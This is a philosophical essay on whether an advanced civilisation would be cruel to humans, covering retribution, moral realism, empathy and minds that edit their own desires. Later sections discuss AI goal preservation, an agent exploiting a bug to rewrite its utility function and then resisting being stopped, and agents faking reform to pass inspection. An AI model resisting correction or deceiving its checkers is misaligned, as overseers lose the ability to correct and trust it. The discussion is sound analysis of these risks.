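The best reason to expect retribution to fade is that blame may depend on not knowing why people act as they do. Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen argued in 2004 that as neuroscience reveals the mechanical causes of behaviour, belief in free will should weaken, and with it the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. An advanced civilisation would presumably understand human brains far better than we do, so by this argument it should be less inclined to blame us. It could still have reason to punish us as a deterrent, because a threat can change what people do whether or not they have free will.

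Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, tested the prediction. Among 244 Americans, those who believed more strongly in free will supported retribution more, but they did not give more support to punishment for its benefits. In an experiment, 46 students read either an attack on free will by the biologist Francis Crick or an unrelated passage. They then recommended a prison sentence for a man who had beaten someone to death. They were told that he had since had a treatment that made him almost certain not to reoffend, and that prison would deter nobody else. Students who had read the attack on free will recommended about five years, and the others about ten.

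In another experiment, with 88 students, articles about the brain that never mentioned free will had a smaller effect in the same direction. The articles also made students blame the man less, which seemed to explain the shorter sentences.

These experiments were small, and several related findings have not held up. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) note that a large replication project failed to reproduce a well-known result that weakening belief in free will makes people cheat. That result did not concern punishment, but Oliver Genschow and colleagues later pooled 145 experiments that had tried to weaken belief in free will, and found that the belief did weaken but no evidence that this changed anything else. Even Shariff and colleagues' result is modest, because students who had just read that free will is an illusion still wanted a harmless man to spend about five years in prison.

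The desire to punish may also be part of the reason people believe in free will, as Clark, Luguri and colleagues argued in *Free to punish* (2014). Replications had mixed results, but they confirmed that people attribute more free will to someone who behaves immorally than to someone who does nothing wrong. If Clark and colleagues are right, a civilisation that wanted to punish humans might keep whatever theory of free will justified doing so.

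Knowing the causes of behaviour can also persuade someone not to punish, even if they still want to. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of making Hitler suffer terribly, and insists that he would never want to carry it out. Althaus and co-authors attribute this restraint to his understanding of the brain.

Many philosophers reject the argument at an earlier step. Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if everything they do has prior causes, as long as they act for their own reasons and could have responded to better ones. A thief who steals for money is responsible, and someone whose hand jerks during a seizure is not, although both movements have causes in the brain. The people who wanted only to restrain the man with the tumour seem to have reasoned this way, since they were willing to blame ordinary criminals. A civilisation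 of compatibilists could know every cause of a human crime and still hold the criminal responsible. But compatibilism doesn't by itself support retribution, because someone can be responsible for a wrong even if it isn't good that they suffer.

Greene and Cohen replied with the case of a man they called Mr Puppet. A team of scientists chose his genes and upbringing so that he would become a criminal, and he did. He is rational and acts for his own reasons, yet he seems less to blame once we know about the scientists. Greene and Cohen argue that everyone is in his position, because nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing. Compatibilists can answer that manipulation by other people differs from ordinary causes.

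That answer would not help the makers of a simulated world much if they had designed humans and could predict what we would do. Like Mr Puppet's scientists, they would share the blame for our crimes by retributivist standards.

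## Would greater knowledge and reason rule out cruelty?

Giving up belief in free will might make a civilisation less vengeful, but a sadist doesn't need to think that the victim is to blame. A more ambitious argument covers every motive for cruelty. Plato's Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly, and people who expect a very old civilisation to be benevolent often seem to have something similar in mind. The argument needs four premises:

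1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes.
2. These moral truths forbid cruelty, including cruelty to humans.
3. A sufficiently rational and well-informed being would know them.
4. Knowing them would move it strongly enough to override any wish to be cruel.

If all four are true, no such being would be cruel.

Moral realists believe there are moral truths of this kind. Derek Parfit, one of the best-known recent realists, compared them to the truths of mathematics, and wrote in *Responses* (2017) that he didn't see how torturing people for fun "could fail to be wrong". When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed academic philosophers in 2020, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. Opponents of realism include J. L. Mackie, who thought that in everyday moral talk people assume objective facts that don't exist, and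 Sharon Street, who thinks that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

Realists can still disagree about what the moral truths are. Parfit argued that nobody could ever deserve to suffer, while Moore, also a realist, thinks wrongdoers do. If Moore is right, a civilisation guided by moral truth might have a duty to make some humans suffer, and learning more about morality would make it more determined to do so.

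### A cruel ruler who makes no mistakes

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has argued that consistency commits a person to morality. Roughly, anyone who acts for reasons has to value their own ability to choose, and it would be inconsistent not to value the same ability in others. Gibbard (1999) replied in *Morality as consistency in living* by imagining an "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the notoriously cruel Roman emperor, who aims to make other people suffer as much as possible. His factual beliefs are true, his reasoning is flawless, and none of his aims conflicts with another. He already knows that his victims can choose and suffer just as he can, and more knowledge would only make him better at hurting them. But if he values his own ability to choose because it is his own, he doesn't contradict himself by caring nothing for theirs.

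Street discussed this character, Caligula, in a 2009 paper. *Varieties of Objectivity* (Kantymir, 2016) explains her view that value came into the world with creatures that valued things. Suppose that one of the first such creatures valued its own survival and another valued its own destruction. Neither was mistaken, because there was no standard for either to fall short of. Once a creature values something, though, it can make mistakes by its own standards, for example by eating a poisonous plant when it wants to live. Street accepts that her view implies that Caligula, by his own standards, has most reason to torture people for fun.

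Street doesn't find it very troubling, because a real Caligula is so unlikely. He would have to lack every ordinary attachment and principle that might count against hurting people, and real people are never so consistent. You can usually argue with a cruel person by pointing out a factual mistake or appealing to something else they care about. If we did meet a Caligula, she says, we could lock him up. We could even tell him that he had most reason to stop, which would be false but might work.

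This is less comforting if Caligula belongs to an advanced civilisation. Its members might never have had the attachments that make him so improbable among humans, and we couldn't lock him up. On Street's view, reasoning can still help when a mind has mixed values. An alien that enjoyed human pain but also cared about fairness might notice the conflict and leave us alone. But it could resolve the conflict just as consistently by deciding that fairness doesn't apply to humans.

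Kantymir objects that Street's theory doesn't fit how people think about morality. People don't examine a parent's values before deciding whether the parent has a reason not to abuse a child, because the harm to the child seems reason enough. This objection supports the view that Caligula is wrong whatever he values, but it doesn't make him any more likely to stop being cruel.

### Can an aim be irrational in itself?

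Parfit thought that some aims are irrational even if they involve no contradiction or factual error. His best-known example is a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, even though he knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. If his indifference is irrational, rationality requires more than consistency, and Caligula's aim may be irrational too.

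Street defended a version of this man in the same 2009 paper. Some odd evolutionary history has made her character, Indy, calm and detached from pain every Tuesday, like a monk walking over hot coals. Indy doesn't seem so irrational, because pain on Tuesdays doesn't really make him suffer. Richard Yetter Chappell replied in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that this changes the case. If somebody locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. His preferences depend on how pain feels to him, not on the day itself.

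Chappell tests whether Indy is really indifferent by asking whether he would rather have a machine make him suffer intensely on Tuesday or moderately on Wednesday. If he chose Tuesday, the machine would first brainwash him into thinking it was Wednesday, so that his usual calm couldn't protect him. Choosing Wednesday would show that he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, while choosing Tuesday would make him look as irrational as Parfit's original man.

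Chappell's reply is convincing, but it doesn't explain why the original man is irrational. A comment on *John Danaher on The Superintelligent Will* suggests that the man seems incoherent because he breaks an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. He leaves future Tuesdays out of his calculations and so gets the wrong answer, and he will regret his decision when Tuesday comes. Caligula has neither problem, because he wants people to suffer every day and won't change his mind.

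Parfit would say that both men make the same mistake by failing to respond to the badness of pain. He thought that everyone has reasons to want to prevent pain, and that this may have no deeper explanation, just as we may be unable to explain why two plus two must equal four. Caligula would agree that pain is awful for the person who feels it but deny that this gives him any reason to prevent it, and he could do so without contradicting himself or anything he observes.

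### Would other minds discover the same morality?

Parfit hoped that people's moral beliefs would largely converge if they knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. If he was right about minds in general, old civilisations might agree about ethics as they presumably agree about arithmetic. But a civilisation might not notice mistakes in its ethics because, unlike mistakes in arithmetic, they need not prevent it from building a starship.

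This difference underlies a well-known objection from Street. Chappell, in *Knowing What Matters*, describes it as starting from the "causal irrelevance" of moral facts, meaning that they play no part in the natural causes that shape our moral beliefs. Evolution favoured people who thought they should protect their children, because such people left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not the belief was true. If there is one true morality, it would be what Street calls a "striking coincidence" for these causes to have led us to it.

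According to Kantymir, Chappell answers that we shouldn't start by treating every consistent morality as equally likely to be true. He thinks pain is overwhelmingly more likely to be bad in itself than good in itself, and that we may rely on such beliefs when we judge how reliable we are about morality. This may well justify humans in believing that pain is bad. But aliens who started from different moral beliefs could defend them in the same way, so Chappell's answer gives no reason to expect that they and humans would come to agree.

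David Copp suggests how evolution could lead a species towards moral truth. In his theory, the true moral code is the one that would best help a society meet its needs, such as stability and peaceful cooperation. Evolution favours beliefs that serve those needs, so moral beliefs should end up roughly right. Street objects that Copp simply assumes moral facts are facts about what societies need. Even if Copp is correct, the code that best met a galactic civilisation's own needs might protect all its members and still allow them to do whatever they liked to humans.

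### From knowing to doing

Philosophers disagree about whether learning that cruelty is wrong would have to affect what the members of an advanced civilisation want. Internalists about motivation think that sincerely judging an act to be wrong always brings some motivation not to do it, while externalists think that someone can make the judgement without having any such motivation. The philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey were almost evenly divided.

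The optimistic argument works only if moral knowledge always outweighs the desire to be cruel, which is a stronger claim than ordinary internalism. Many internalists believe only that a moral judgement produces some motivation, which a stronger desire can outweigh. A person who thinks it wrong to eat pork may feel a twinge of guilt and still order bacon.

Parfit's realism doesn't guarantee that greater knowledge and reason would rule out cruelty. As Julia Driver explains in a chapter of Kirchin's *Reading Parfit* (2017), Parfit thought that people have reason to avoid pain whatever they desire, and on views of this kind reasons have no necessary connection with motivation. So Parfit could say that Caligula has a reason to stop being cruel even though he has no desire to. But Caligula might recognise that reason and carry on. Street ties reasons to what the agent already cares about, so a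 reason the agent recognises has some motivating force, but then Caligula has no reason to stop. It is hard to find a theory on which morality both applies to him and is sure to motivate him.

Realists can reply that anyone who ignores a reason they recognise is irrational, so a fully rational Caligula would stop. Perhaps he would, but an advanced civilisation need not be rational in this sense. Its technology shows that it is good at finding means to its ends, but it could have built that technology without responding to moral reasons.

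Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a different problem, which he says is about deliberation, not motivation. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five. He points out that by another standard, which he calls "ought-twin", we ought to let the five die. A visitor could know every truth about both standards and still have to decide which to follow. Saying that we ought to follow the first doesn't settle the choice, because we also ought-twin to follow the second. An alien civilisation might therefore know our morality in every detail without living by it, as a historian can know the laws of a dead religion.

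Clarke-Doane argues that settling what to do takes a commitment or intention, which is different from knowing what one ought to do. If he is right, how a civilisation treats us depends on its commitments as well as its moral knowledge. Citing Bernard Williams, he notes that someone who saves a drowning child doesn't first need to know that saving the child would be good. A civilisation could likewise be kind without having any moral theory.

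### An all-knowing being and a merely advanced one

Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of religion, has given perhaps the most careful argument from knowledge to goodness. In *The Coherence of Theism* (1977), he argues that a being who knows everything and is perfectly free, as God is thought to be, must also be perfectly good. By "perfectly free" he means that no irrational desire or other outside cause influences the being's choices. He says that recognising an act as good gives one a reason to do it, and that people who see which act would be best but don't do it are held back by a contrary desire. God has no such desires and no false beliefs about what is good, so he never does wrong.

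The usual objection is that removing bad desires doesn't supply good ones. Without his wish to make people suffer, Caligula may just lose interest in them. David Hume thought that reason alone never moves anyone to act. If he was right, a being whose only desires came from reason would do nothing. Swinburne can answer that seeing what is good is enough to move a being with no contrary desires. His proof therefore depends on a strong form of internalism. It also assumes that a wish for others to suffer would be irrational, and Street and Parfit disagree about that.

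Even if Swinburne is right about God, his argument doesn't extend to a civilisation that is only very advanced. Such a civilisation could know far more than humans about physics and biology but no more about ethics. It would also have desires that came from evolution or from its designers, and Swinburne himself explains human wrongdoing by saying that such desires can override our better judgement. Unlike Swinburne's God, who is a single being and can't do wrong, a civilisation has many members, and greater knowledge might make most of them kinder but leave a few unchanged.

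### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. On this view, being clever doesn't make an agent good. A doctor who knows how to relieve pain also knows a good deal about how to cause it, and that knowledge doesn't determine how the doctor will use it.

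*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that people too often take for granted that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. It uses Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. If his indifference is irrational, a mind that became rational enough might give it up, and a cruel mind might give up cruelty in the same way. The essay presents this only as a possibility, and still estimates an 8 per cent chance that artificial intelligence will end humanity.

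Bostrom anticipated the objection that moral truths would motivate any fully rational agent. Even if they would, he argued, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack something else that full rationality requires. This reply protects his orthogonality thesis by limiting it to a narrower ability than full rationality. Someone who thinks advanced civilisations will be wise as well as clever can therefore accept the thesis and remain optimistic about how they would treat humans.

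We also can't infer from the thesis how common cruel minds are, because it concerns only which minds are possible. Minds devoted to relieving human suffering are just as possible as minds devoted to causing it, and countless possible goals have nothing to do with human feelings. To estimate how many intelligent beings are cruel, we would have to know what process produced them and which goals it tends to produce.

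The word "almost" is also needed, because some goals are too complicated for a simple mind to have. Sadism is one of them, since it requires some idea of what others feel. Up to a point, then, greater intelligence makes sadism possible.

### Knowing about pain and sharing it

David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, thinks that this leaves out the most important kind of knowledge. Someone whose hand is on a hot stove doesn't need a moral theory to want the pain to stop, because the urge to end agony is part of what it feels like. Pearce infers that anyone who fully understood another's agony would be moved to end it, so a sadist must not fully understand what the victim feels. He cites people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched, as a partial illustration. He argues that a superintelligence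 with this kind of access to every point of view would care about them all.

Psychologists distinguish between two abilities that Pearce treats as one. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels, and affective empathy is feeling something similar oneself. A swindler needs cognitive empathy to work out what will frighten an elderly customer, but affective empathy would get in the way. A sadist also needs cognitive empathy. The sadistic participants in Chester's migraine experiment believed that the victim was suffering, and they enjoyed it.

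Pearce could reply that they didn't fully understand, because they had only heard about the victim's migraine and hadn't felt it. That is true, but it doesn't show that members of an advanced civilisation would feel human pain themselves. They could predict, measure and cause it without ever feeling it, and a sadist among them would have no reason to acquire knowledge that might spoil the pleasure.

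Sharing a victim's pain might not be enough to prevent cruelty either. Suppose an alien connected its nervous system to a human prisoner's and felt everything the prisoner felt. It would badly want its own pain to stop, but the easiest way to stop it would be to disconnect. It would then know exactly what the prisoner was going through, and might continue anyway. Some people who have endured a brutal initiation happily put others through it, even though they know from experience how it feels.

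Pearce would say that the alien is still making a mistake, because it treats pain as less important when someone else feels it. He thinks pain is bad wherever it occurs, and that a mind that saw the world accurately would give no special weight to its own. But this is a moral claim, much like Parfit's, and a sadist can reject it without being wrong about what anyone feels. We could make the claim true by definition by saying that fully understanding a pain includes wanting to end it. But then we would have no reason to assume that an advanced civilisation fully understood human pain.

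Pearce's argument is stronger for beings that can't help sharing what others feel. If pain spread automatically between members of a species, anyone who hurt another member would feel the pain too, so sadism would be hard to sustain. Humans would benefit only if these beings also felt our pain.

### How much confidence the argument needs

The optimistic argument works only if all its premises are true, so doubts about them multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone thinks moral realism has a 60 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, they are 90 per cent confident that the moral truths forbid cruelty to humans. If so, they think there is a 70 per cent chance that the members of an advanced civilisation would know this, and, if they did know, a 30 per cent chance that the knowledge would override any cruel desire. The chance that the whole argument succeeds is then

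0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 per cent.

The remaining 89 per cent is the chance that reason and knowledge alone wouldn't prevent cruelty. The chance that the civilisation is cruel is lower, because it might be harmless for many other reasons. If the same person would otherwise have put the chance of a cruel motive at 10 per cent, the argument should lower their estimate only to about 9 per cent.

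Someone who takes the other two premises for granted would still need to be about 95 per cent sure of moral realism and, given realism, 95 per cent sure that moral knowledge overrides every contrary desire, for the argument to justify 90 per cent confidence that an advanced civilisation would not be cruel. Few people could defend that much confidence in either claim. Most of the philosophers in the survey favoured realism, but far fewer than 95 per cent did, and they were evenly divided over a much weaker claim about motivation.

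In the illustration, becoming certain of moral realism would by itself raise the chance that the argument succeeds only from 11 to 19 per cent. Becoming certain that moral knowledge overrides cruel desires would raise it to 38 per cent. An optimist therefore has more to gain from showing that moral truths would motivate an alien than from showing that they exist.

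## What happens to cruel motives when minds can rewrite themselves?

A sadist unmoved by moral arguments might still stop hurting people if there were an easier way to get the same satisfaction. Humans already alter their moods with drugs, and an advanced civilisation could presumably edit its members' desires and feelings directly. Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, expects that once people can modify their desires, anyone will be able to reprogram their brain to be perfectly satisfied all the time. A member who enjoyed cruelty could then produce the same pleasure at will without a victim, and one who didn't want the craving could delete it. Real victims are also more trouble, because someone has to catch them, guard them and keep them alive, and other members may object.

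This substitution argument doesn't require the sadist to become kinder, so it avoids most of the difficulties of the argument from moral truth. But it assumes the sadist wants a feeling. Some may, while others want the suffering itself or think justice requires it.

### Would an illusion be enough?

Suppose three members of an advanced civilisation hurt humans. The pleasure-seeker does it only for the thrill. The committed sadist wants humans to suffer whether or not there is any thrill in it. The retributivist thinks the humans deserve it.

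The philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about an "experience machine" helps to tell these motives apart. The machine could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and convince them it was real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do these things and not just feel as if they were doing them. Now suppose the machine offers the illusion of tormenting real humans and erases the memory of plugging in. The pleasure-seeker has every reason to accept. The committed sadist would refuse because no human would suffer, and the retributivist would refuse because the guilty would go unpunished.

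It is hard to say how many human sadists are pleasure-seekers. The sadists in Chester's migraine experiment enjoyed hurting someone when a report was their only evidence of the harm, but they believed the report, so we don't know whether they would have chosen to be fooled. According to *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, some sadists want to witness the suffering or otherwise confirm that it happened. A pleasure-seeker might want that too, since doubt could reduce the pleasure. It would be more revealing to ask sadists whether they would accept a feeling of certainty that they knew in advance would be false.

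People's attachment to reality may also be weaker than Nozick thought. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, and only about half wanted to leave. People may therefore be reluctant to plug in partly because they don't want to give up a familiar life. A sadist who refused an illusion at first might be content with it after a few years.

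A sadist who insisted on real suffering would still not need humans from Earth, because a civilisation able to simulate people who feel could create as many victims as its sadists wanted. That might keep us safe, but it wouldn't reduce the amount of suffering.

### Gandhi and the pill

Unlike the experience machine, an edit to one's own motives need not involve deception. After the edit, a committed sadist could know that no human was suffering and no longer mind. The main reason to doubt that a sadist would choose this is goal preservation, the tendency of an agent to protect its present aims from change. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their aims, because an agent that stops pursuing an aim is less likely to achieve it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation of the paper, Omohundro gave the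 example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the aim of burning them, it would spend the future working against what it now wants.

*Preference stability* explains the idea with a story about Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Somebody offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would then commit murders, and he thinks that would be bad even if he enjoyed them by then.

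The same reasoning applies to a cruel agent offered a pill that would make it compassionate. Suppose that Gandhi would murder ten people after taking his pill, and that the cruel agent will torment ten people unless it takes the compassion pill. Each act counts as −1 for someone who opposes it and +1 for someone who wants it.

| Choice | People harmed | Score by present values | Score by the values the pill would give |
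|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gandhi takes the pill | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Cruel agent refuses | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Cruel agent takes the pill | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gandhi and the cruel agent both have to decide with the values they have now. Gandhi refuses because he rates staying as he is at 0 and changing at −10, and the cruel agent refuses because it rates them at 10 and 0. The cruel agent might have been very glad of the change once it became compassionate, but it has to decide while it is still cruel.

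Gandhi might make an exception and take a pill that made him willing to kill if doing so served his present values. A LessWrong user, erratio, asks what he should do if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous artificial intelligence. If he cared more about the number of deaths than about not killing anyone himself, he might take the pill. A cruel agent could likewise make itself compassionate for a while if that would let it cause more suffering later.

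### Which of the three would edit themselves?

The next table compares the options open to the pleasure-seeker, the committed sadist and the retributivist, again with invented numbers and judged by the values each holds now. Each gets 10 from a real victim, as pleasure, suffering or justice respectively, and we deduct 3 for the trouble. We deduct only 1 for using an imitation that feels nothing, and 1 for editing their own mind. The edit gives the pleasure-seeker 12, because it can produce more pleasure than a victim can.

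| Option | Pleasure-seeker | Committed sadist | Retributivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hurt a real victim | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Use an imitation | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Edit the mind | 12 − 1 = 11 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −5 − 1 = −6 |

The pleasure-seeker edits itself, while the status-seeker and the retributivist go on hurting humans. The retributivist likes editing least because it would also lose 5 for betraying a principle. A mother might feel much better if she took a pill that stopped her wanting her daughter's murderer to suffer. But if she thinks he deserves to suffer, she may also feel that taking it would mean abandoning her daughter.

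The pleasure-seeker's choice depends partly on how much effort victims take. If they took none, a real victim would be worth 10, still less than the 11 from editing. But if direct pleasure were also worth only 10, editing would be worth 9 and the pleasure-seeker would choose the victim. A far more powerful civilisation could probably hurt humans with very little effort, so the substitution argument is strongest if engineered pleasure is better than the old kind, or if other members make trouble for anyone who keeps victims.

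Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a more general version of this result. They modelled an agent that can replace its own utility function, the rule by which it scores what happens, at any step. In simplified notation, let u₀ be the agent's present utility function, uₖ the one it will have after k steps, and xₖ what has happened by then. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much weight each step gets compared with the one before. A "hedonistic" agent judges each moment by whatever values it will have at the time, so it tries to maximise the expected value of

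u₀(x₀) + γu₁(x₁) + γ²u₂(x₂) + …

A "realistic" agent foresees how an edit would change its behaviour, and judges the whole future by its present values:

u₀(x₀) + γu₀(x₁) + γ²u₀(x₂) + …

If scores run from 0 to 1, the hedonistic agent's best plan is to adopt a utility function that gives 1 to everything. Its total is then 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, whatever happens in the world. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug and uses it to make this change, after which it has no reason to play good chess. A realistic program that found the same bug would keep its utility function, because it would predict that changing it would lead to fewer wins.

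The pleasure-seeker resembles the hedonistic agent, while the committed sadist and the retributivist resemble the realistic one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly concludes that an agent whose aims rule out deluding itself will not change those aims to allow it.

A hedonistic agent could still be dangerous after editing itself. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case it would care only about surviving to enjoy its bliss, and could be very hard to stop. It might kill humans who threatened its power supply, but it would have no reason to make them suffer.

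### How firmly would a cruel agent hold on to its cruelty?

Rationality may not require agents to preserve their goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent who drops a goal never fails to do what a goal they hold requires, because they no longer have the goal by the time any failure happens. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and on the second day no longer cares about the wall. By the paper's argument, Marian was never irrational. The critic replies that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew that her decision would prevent it.

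The critic seems right about anyone who wants the wall to be blue, rather than wanting to succeed at whatever they are doing. A committed sadist wants humans to suffer next year, even if the sadist has stopped wanting it by then. In any case, Southan says in the same discussion that the paper claims only that agents could change their goals without being irrational, not that they will. That claim gives a sadist no reason to reform.

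A bigger weakness of the Gandhi argument is that it treats an agent as having one overriding aim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that evolved agents, including humans, have no single utility function and have to compromise between the things they want. Suppose a sadist gives a weight w to real suffering and the remaining 1 − w to its own pleasure. With the numbers in the second table, a real victim is still worth 7 and an edit is worth 12(1 − w) − 1. The sadist therefore edits if

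12(1 − w) − 1 > 7, or w < 1/3.

It could also give itself the engineered pleasure and keep the victim, which lowers the limit slightly, to 0.3. Under these assumptions, a sadist that cared mostly about pleasure and a little about the suffering itself would give up cruelty.

Mixed motives also make gradual change possible. Sotala imagines someone who finds permanent bliss unappealing but has a bad day and adjusts their brain to feel slightly better. Bliss then seems less unappealing, so they make another adjustment. A sadist could lose interest in victims through a series of small edits, without deciding to. A mild taste for revenge could also grow stronger in the same way. *Preference stability* notes that less advanced agents may not understand which changes would preserve their preferences, so a civilisation new to editing might change its members' motives a good deal by accident.

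Some members of the civilisation might refuse to edit themselves even if it would give them everything they wanted. *AI prediction case study 5* criticises Omohundro for citing people who want to improve themselves as evidence for his theory without counting the many who don't. A member who enjoyed hurting humans but felt uneasy about altering its own brain might keep that motive.

### Sadists who wish they weren't

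Someone can want a thing and also wish they didn't want it. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. He described an unwilling addict, who hates craving a drug, and a willing addict, who is happy to crave it. He also described a "wanton", who follows whichever craving is strongest and doesn't care which it is.

An unwilling sadist would remove the sadism as soon as it was safe and easy. Goal preservation wouldn't prevent this, because the sadist already wants to be rid of it. A willing sadist would keep it. A wanton might do either, depending on whether the chance to edit itself or the chance to hurt someone came first. The substitution argument thus works for unwilling sadists as well as for pleasure-seekers, so how widely it applies depends heavily on how many sadists are unwilling.

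Psychologists have not established what would happen to cruel motives if humans could rewrite their own minds, but they have asked people whether they want to change related traits. *Pandora's Box* describes a study that followed 467 people through 16 weekly sessions. They generally didn't want to change their levels of Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy. Those who did want to change were more likely to do so, and exercises designed to make people more agreeable helped.

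Most of those 467 people presumably had fairly ordinary levels of these traits, and someone with very little psychopathy has no reason to want less. Comparing people who have a lot of a trait with people who have little is more informative. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* reviews such comparisons. People usually want more of what they lack; shy people, for example, tend to want to be more outgoing. If psychopathic people disliked their psychopathy, they should be keener than others to reduce it, but the review reports no correlation between how psychopathic people are and how much they want to change it, and none for narcissism either. People high in Machiavellianism tended to want more of it.

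None of these results is about sadism, but PsyPost's *Narcissists, psychopaths and sadists often believe they are morally superior* does cover it. People who think well of their own character are unlikely to seek treatment. However, PsyPost's *New psychology research suggests people have more insight into their personality impairments* reports that people are more aware of such problems than psychologists had assumed. That study used easily available volunteers, and the researchers said that future studies should include people with more serious problems.

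Ackerman (2025), in *Exploring Characteristics and Predictors Associated with Lack of Desire for Volitional Personality Change*, notes that the number of people who say they want to change their personalities depends partly on whether researchers ask about desires or goals. Ackerman also finds very little research on people who don't want to change. The evidence on related traits suggests that many sadists would keep their sadism, but any figure would be a guess. People surveyed today would also have to work hard for months to change, and some who don't want to might agree if it took an afternoon.

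### Pressure and screening

A willing sadist might still accept an edit if other members of its civilisation insisted. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects agents to change their goals when refusing would lead to an outcome they consider worse. For example, a "criminal system" might agree to add respect for the law to its values to avoid imprisonment. A defeated army of machines might accept new values that kept some of its old ones to avoid destruction.

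The outcome depends on whether the others punish the act or the desire. Suppose they impose a penalty of 20 for hurting humans. The committed sadist in the second table would then score −13 for hurting a real victim, −1 for editing itself and 0 for doing nothing, so it would leave humans alone and keep the desire. It might act on that desire centuries later if the law changed. To make it edit itself, the others would have to penalise the desire, for instance by locking up anyone who had it. If that penalty were also 20, doing nothing would score −20 and editing still only −1. Even the retributivist would then prefer to edit itself.

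Other members would also need to check that the change was real and lasting. A sadist could pretend to have taken the treatment, or arrange in advance for the old desire to return after the inspection. If sadists did not carry out the inspections themselves, a civilisation that understood minds well enough to rewrite them could probably detect either deception.

It might be easier to prevent new sadists than to reform existing ones. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) propose screening for what they call malevolence, meaning very high levels of sadism, psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism. They think screening would be especially important for whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would scan a person's brain and run a working copy on a computer. The first people copied might have enormous power over what came next, so a malevolent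 person among them could be disastrous. But Althaus and Baumann concede that competition might bring malevolence back even if all the first copies were kind.

Humans struggle to tell who is malevolent because clever sadists can lie on questionnaires and charm their colleagues. Althaus and Baumann suggest developing tests that are hard to cheat, such as brain scans for signs of pleasure while someone watches a person or animal in pain. Such tests would need much more research, and some results would inevitably be wrong.

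Althaus and Baumann don't recommend genetic enhancement as such, but they argue that if people do begin to choose their children's genes, it would be wise to select against malevolent traits. For example, parents using in vitro fertilisation could avoid embryos whose genetic scores for these traits were above the 99th percentile. This would hardly change the average level of these traits in the population. They think larger shifts could backfire, since too much trust makes people easy to exploit.

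Embryo selection of this kind would miss most of the people it was meant to screen out. Althaus and Baumann estimate that genes account for roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in adult personality. Suppose, for illustration, that the figure for malevolence is 40 per cent, that the trait follows a bell curve, and that scientists can measure the genetic contribution perfectly. Rejecting embryos with the top 1 per cent of genetic scores would then screen out only about a fifth of the people who would have ended up in the most malevolent 1 per cent. About four-fifths of the rejected embryos would never have reached that level.

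An advanced civilisation could remove cruel motives much more effectively if it designed its new members' minds directly. A mind that doesn't exist yet has no goals to protect, so goal preservation would not be an obstacle. The result would depend on what the designers wanted. Althaus and Baumann say that most parents want kind children, but warn that a government could label its opponents psychopaths, or breed out independence as an "antisocial tendency".

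### Editing that makes cruelty worse

The sadists in Chester's experiments felt worse after hurting somebody. If they could have edited their minds, they might have removed the desire to hurt people, but they could equally have removed the bad mood. They could also have removed guilt, boredom and disgust, all of which can make a cruel person stop.

Second-order desires can also work against kindness. A retributivist who pities a prisoner may regard the pity as a weakness, just as the unwilling addict regards the craving. If so, the retributivist would delete the pity. Human soldiers and guards have often had to overcome revulsion before taking part in atrocities, and some never overcame it. A government with editing technology could remove that revulsion from a whole army, or make its soldiers hate the enemy more than any propaganda could.

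Editing could even create a desire for retribution where there was none. Omohundro's talk lists a few unusual cases in which an agent would want to change its own goals. In one, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire to punish anyone who harms it, even when doing so leaves it much worse off, and then prove this to its enemies to deter them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a more pleasant version, in which an agent makes itself value honouring contracts so that others will trade with it.

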